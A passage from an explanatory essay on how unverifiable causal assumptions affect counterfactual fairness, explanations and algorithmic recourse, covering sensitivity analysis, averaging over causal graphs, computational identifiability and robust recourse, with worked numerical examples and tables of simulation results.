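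Sensitivity analysis goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Researchers usually assume a range of strengths for a hidden cause's effects on the treatment and the outcome, then recalculate the result for each (*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, 2025).

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to counterfactuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as a different race. In the paper's main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance-exam score. Race affects both, and earlier grades affect the exam score. Earlier grades and the exam score are each a function of their causes plus an exogenous variable. Kilbertus and colleagues first assume that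 the two exogenous variables are independent, estimate them, and train the predictor on these estimates alone. Race doesn't affect the exogenous variables, so the predictor is fair if the causal model is right.

They then fit a second model in which the exogenous variables have a correlation p, which stands for a hidden common cause such as family income. This model plays the part of the real world and supplies the scores each student would have had if their race had been different. The predictor f still uses the first model to process these scores, so its output may change. Unfairness is the average of

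[f(actual scores) − f(scores if of another race)]²

and an expert can judge whether a p large enough to make it unacceptable is plausible.

As p moved away from zero, unfairness jumped, stayed fairly flat while p was between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. It was always lower than that of two ordinary predictors, though Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. Data from a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar curve.

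This is less reassuring than it seems, because the hidden cause connects the two scores but not race. Suppose that changing a student's race would raise both scores by one point. In the model fitted with p = 0, half of the exam increase might come through better earlier grades. With a larger p, all of it might come directly from race. The total is one point either way, because the data determine it. If all the effects were linear and the fitting did not penalise large weights, unfairness would be zero for every p. A hidden cause related to race itself could increase unfairness much more, but the experiment didn't include one.

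A correlation between two exogenous variables is also hard for an expert to judge, whereas a photographer can judge whether the studio could have this effect. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the hidden cause explicitly from those that only allow the baseline assumption to fail by some amount, and stresses the value of interpretable results.

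Researchers can vary other assumptions in the same way. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examine faults in the data, such as a company that judges its hiring model against biased performance reviews. They add the fault to a causal graph, limit its strength, and use a solver to find the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. Across 14 datasets, realistic faults could make this range too wide to be useful. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, was the most robust measure, while measures that also depend on the true outcomes were more fragile. Even a range too wide to be useful is worth reporting, because an auditor who sees it knows not to certify the model.

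### Averaging over causal graphs

A researcher with several plausible graphs can calculate the answer under each and average the answers, weighted by each graph's probability. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single network, *CAFE*, to approximate this average. They generated random graphs, functions and noise, and simulated individuals with and without an intervention, keeping each individual's noise the same. The network takes a dataset, one individual's values and an intervention, and outputs a probability distribution for that individual's outcome without selecting a graph.

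This works within a restricted class of models, in which the graph has no loops, researchers observe every variable, each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise, and the noise terms are independent. Under some technical conditions, the graph and unlimited data determine every individual's counterfactual outcome, so any remaining uncertainty is about the graph.

In one test, a treatment, an outcome and a third variable all had correlations of 0.5 with one another. Six causal orders fit these data equally well. The table shows what each order implies for someone whose treatment rises by six units.

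| Causal order | Change in outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome before treatment (three orders) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Treatment first (two orders) | +3 | 1/3 |
| Third variable, treatment, outcome | +2 | 1/6 |

The mean change is about 1.3, a value that none of the graphs predicts, so a report should give the whole distribution. More data brought the network's output closer to this distribution but could not show which order was right. The probabilities depend on treating all six orders as equally likely beforehand. If an expert knows that the outcome can't affect the treatment, three orders remain, and the probabilities become 2/3 for +3 and 1/3 for +2.

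Averaging over graphs would not have revealed the problem with grey hair, because the two models that gave opposite answers for a grey-haired young man have the same graph. Han and colleagues assume additive noise, which neither model has, and no hidden causes such as the studio.

### Can an answer be recovered in practice?

Even when data determine an answer in principle, a limited sample and an imperfect method may not recover it. Bynum and colleagues call a quantity computationally identifiable if a search finds an estimator for which

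P(|estimate − true answer| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The researcher chooses the tolerated error ε, the tolerated failure rate δ, a probability distribution over causal models, and the kinds of estimator to search. They then simulate many causal models from that distribution, train an estimator on some of them, and count how often its error is at most ε on the others.

The result holds only for those choices. In the simulations, going from 100 to 1,000 observations maintained or improved estimates of average effects but could make estimates of individual effects substantially worse. On the same kind of data, one type of network explained 47% of the variation in individual effects and another explained 89%, because only the second learned to match each individual with their counterfactual pair. Matching may also be harder among 1,000 observations than among 100. An ideal estimator could ignore any observations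 it didn't need, so the decline with more observations comes from the search rather than from a lack of information in the data.

A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the question can't be answered. A successful search can also mislead, because its answer may come from the researcher's assumptions. For example, if every simulated model assumes that grey hair stays grey as people age, an estimator will quickly learn that a grey-haired young man would be grey when old.

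### When the answer is advice

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to change an unfavourable decision. Someone who takes a second job because a bank's explanation recommended a higher income has wasted the effort if the bank refuses them again. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* proves that nobody can generally guarantee that such advice will work without knowing the true structural functions if the action affects other features. In its example, the prediction for one person can be wrong by any amount.

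It offers two alternatives. One assumes additive, normally distributed noise and uses a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over the functions that could fit the data. Averaging over these functions gives a distribution of outcomes for this person. The other makes no assumption about the form of the functions. It takes people who share the features that the action can't affect, and estimates how the action would turn out across that group. Both look for the cheapest action that satisfies

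mean approval score − γ × standard deviation ≥ 0.5

where γ sets the safety margin. With γ = 2, a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08 give 0.44, so the method rejects the action.

The table shows how often the advice worked in a simulated loan application with seven variables. Cost is the size of the recommended change relative to the range of the features.

| How the method predicts the effects of an action | Success, linear classifier | Cost, linear classifier | Success, random forest |
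|---|---|---|---|
| True structural functions | 100% | 15.8% | 100% |
| One fitted linear model | 19% | 15.4% | 94% |
| One fitted kernel model | 41% | 15.6% | 92% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 18.0% | 100% |
| Group of similar people | 94% | 23.7% | 100% |

With the linear classifier, the changes recommended using the single fitted models were almost as large as those recommended using the true functions, but most of them failed. The smallest change that works takes an applicant only just over the bank's threshold, so a small error in the functions is enough to make it fail. The other two methods succeeded far more often because they recommended larger changes.

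*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* recommends the individual version when the exogenous variables describe lasting facts about the person. The group version may suit cases where these variables also describe circumstances that can change before the next application.

Both methods need the correct graph and assume no hidden common causes. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes a known structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* addresses that uncertainty. In its mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that changes both savings and debt works under both.

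Some people have no action that succeeds under every candidate graph. In a simulation with 20 variables, a strict method that required such an action found advice for 341 of 1,000 people. The advice worked for 251 of them and failed for 90. A looser method, which required success under only a set share of the graphs, gave advice to 436 people, but it worked for only 184 and failed for 252. Even the strict method's advice failed about a quarter of the time, possibly because the functions fitted to each graph were inaccurate.

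### Why is it hard to find the wrong assumption?

Suppose researchers photograph people when they are young and again decades later, and the classifier labels fewer of the later photographs "old" than an explanation predicted. The generator may add too many wrinkles, the structural functions may give too many people grey hair, or these people may age differently from the celebrities in CelebA. The failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

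A correct prediction doesn't show that the assumptions hold either, because errors can cancel. In the earlier example of a classifier that responds to wrinkles or grey hair, old age gave a 60% chance of wrinkles and a 50% chance of grey hair, and the correct probability of the label "old" was 0.8. Suppose the generator adds wrinkles only 20% of the time, while the functions give a 75% chance of grey hair. The explanation still gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. But if the person would dye their hair, it gives 0.2 instead of the correct 0.6. Correcting only the functions would change the original answer to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a researcher who checked only that answer would think the correction had made the explanation worse.

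Han and colleagues found that methods with different errors can get the same score. They used a simulated production line to ask whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. One method found no causal path from the force to the inspection result. Another put the result before the force in the causal order. A third could recover the right causal relations but had inaccurate functions. At one force, all three were right for about 93% of parts, the same as assuming that nothing would change. At twice that force, the third method was right every time and the other two only 12% of the time. The second test therefore distinguished the method with inaccurate functions from the two with wrong causal relations, but it could not show which of those two errors a method had made.

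Similarly, in the loan simulation, the same linear approach to the structural functions gave advice that worked 19% of the time for one classifier and 94% of the time for another, so successful advice is poor evidence that the functions are right.

Sensitivity analysis still depends on unverified assumptions, because it usually varies one and holds the others fixed, perhaps at false values. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump in unfairness in their analysis came from slightly wrong functions, not from the hidden cause they were varying. Adding up the results of separate analyses doesn't work either, because Fawkes and colleagues found that faults combine non-linearly. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight assumptions with three settings each give 6,561 cases.

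It helps to test the classifier, the generator and the causal model separately where possible. No test covers everything, but a failure in one narrows down the cause.

### Should explainers make causal claims at all?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that causal claims depend on experiments, or something close to them, and on assumptions about hidden causes, the class of models and measurement. It describes these conditions as "often nontrivial to meet" in high-dimensional deep learning. It favours having qualified experts verify a system's outputs over using explainers that try to make the system's workings clear to users.

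The objection applies to much of the evidence so far, including the functions for grey hair and StarGAN's edits. But running a classifier on a given image requires no causal assumptions. Verifying outputs also doesn't answer the counterfactual question. For example, experts could establish that a hiring model rejects qualified women without learning whether it would have accepted a particular woman if she had been a man.

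Bjøru and colleagues accept that their explanations depend on assumptions, and argue that stating these assumptions lets people interpret an explanation in the context in which the explainer produced it. Methods that avoid a causal model also make assumptions. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* points out that most searches for contrastive examples treat features as if people could change each one independently. An applicant who follows advice from such a search relies on that assumption, usually without knowing it.

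A report should list its assumptions and show how each one affects the answer. In the makeup example, it could state that adding makeup would have changed the label for 40% to 44% of the young women if the assumed graph is right, and for 35% if makeup doesn't affect how noses and eyebrows look. It should add that both figures rely on StarGAN's edits. A makeup artist who knows nothing about causal models could then judge which figure is more believable.

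Even a clear statement may not protect people who don't read it closely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. Where a mistake would be serious, it may be safer to give only answers that hold under every plausible assumption. The strict recourse method applied this rule to causal graphs and gave no advice to 659 of 1,000 people.
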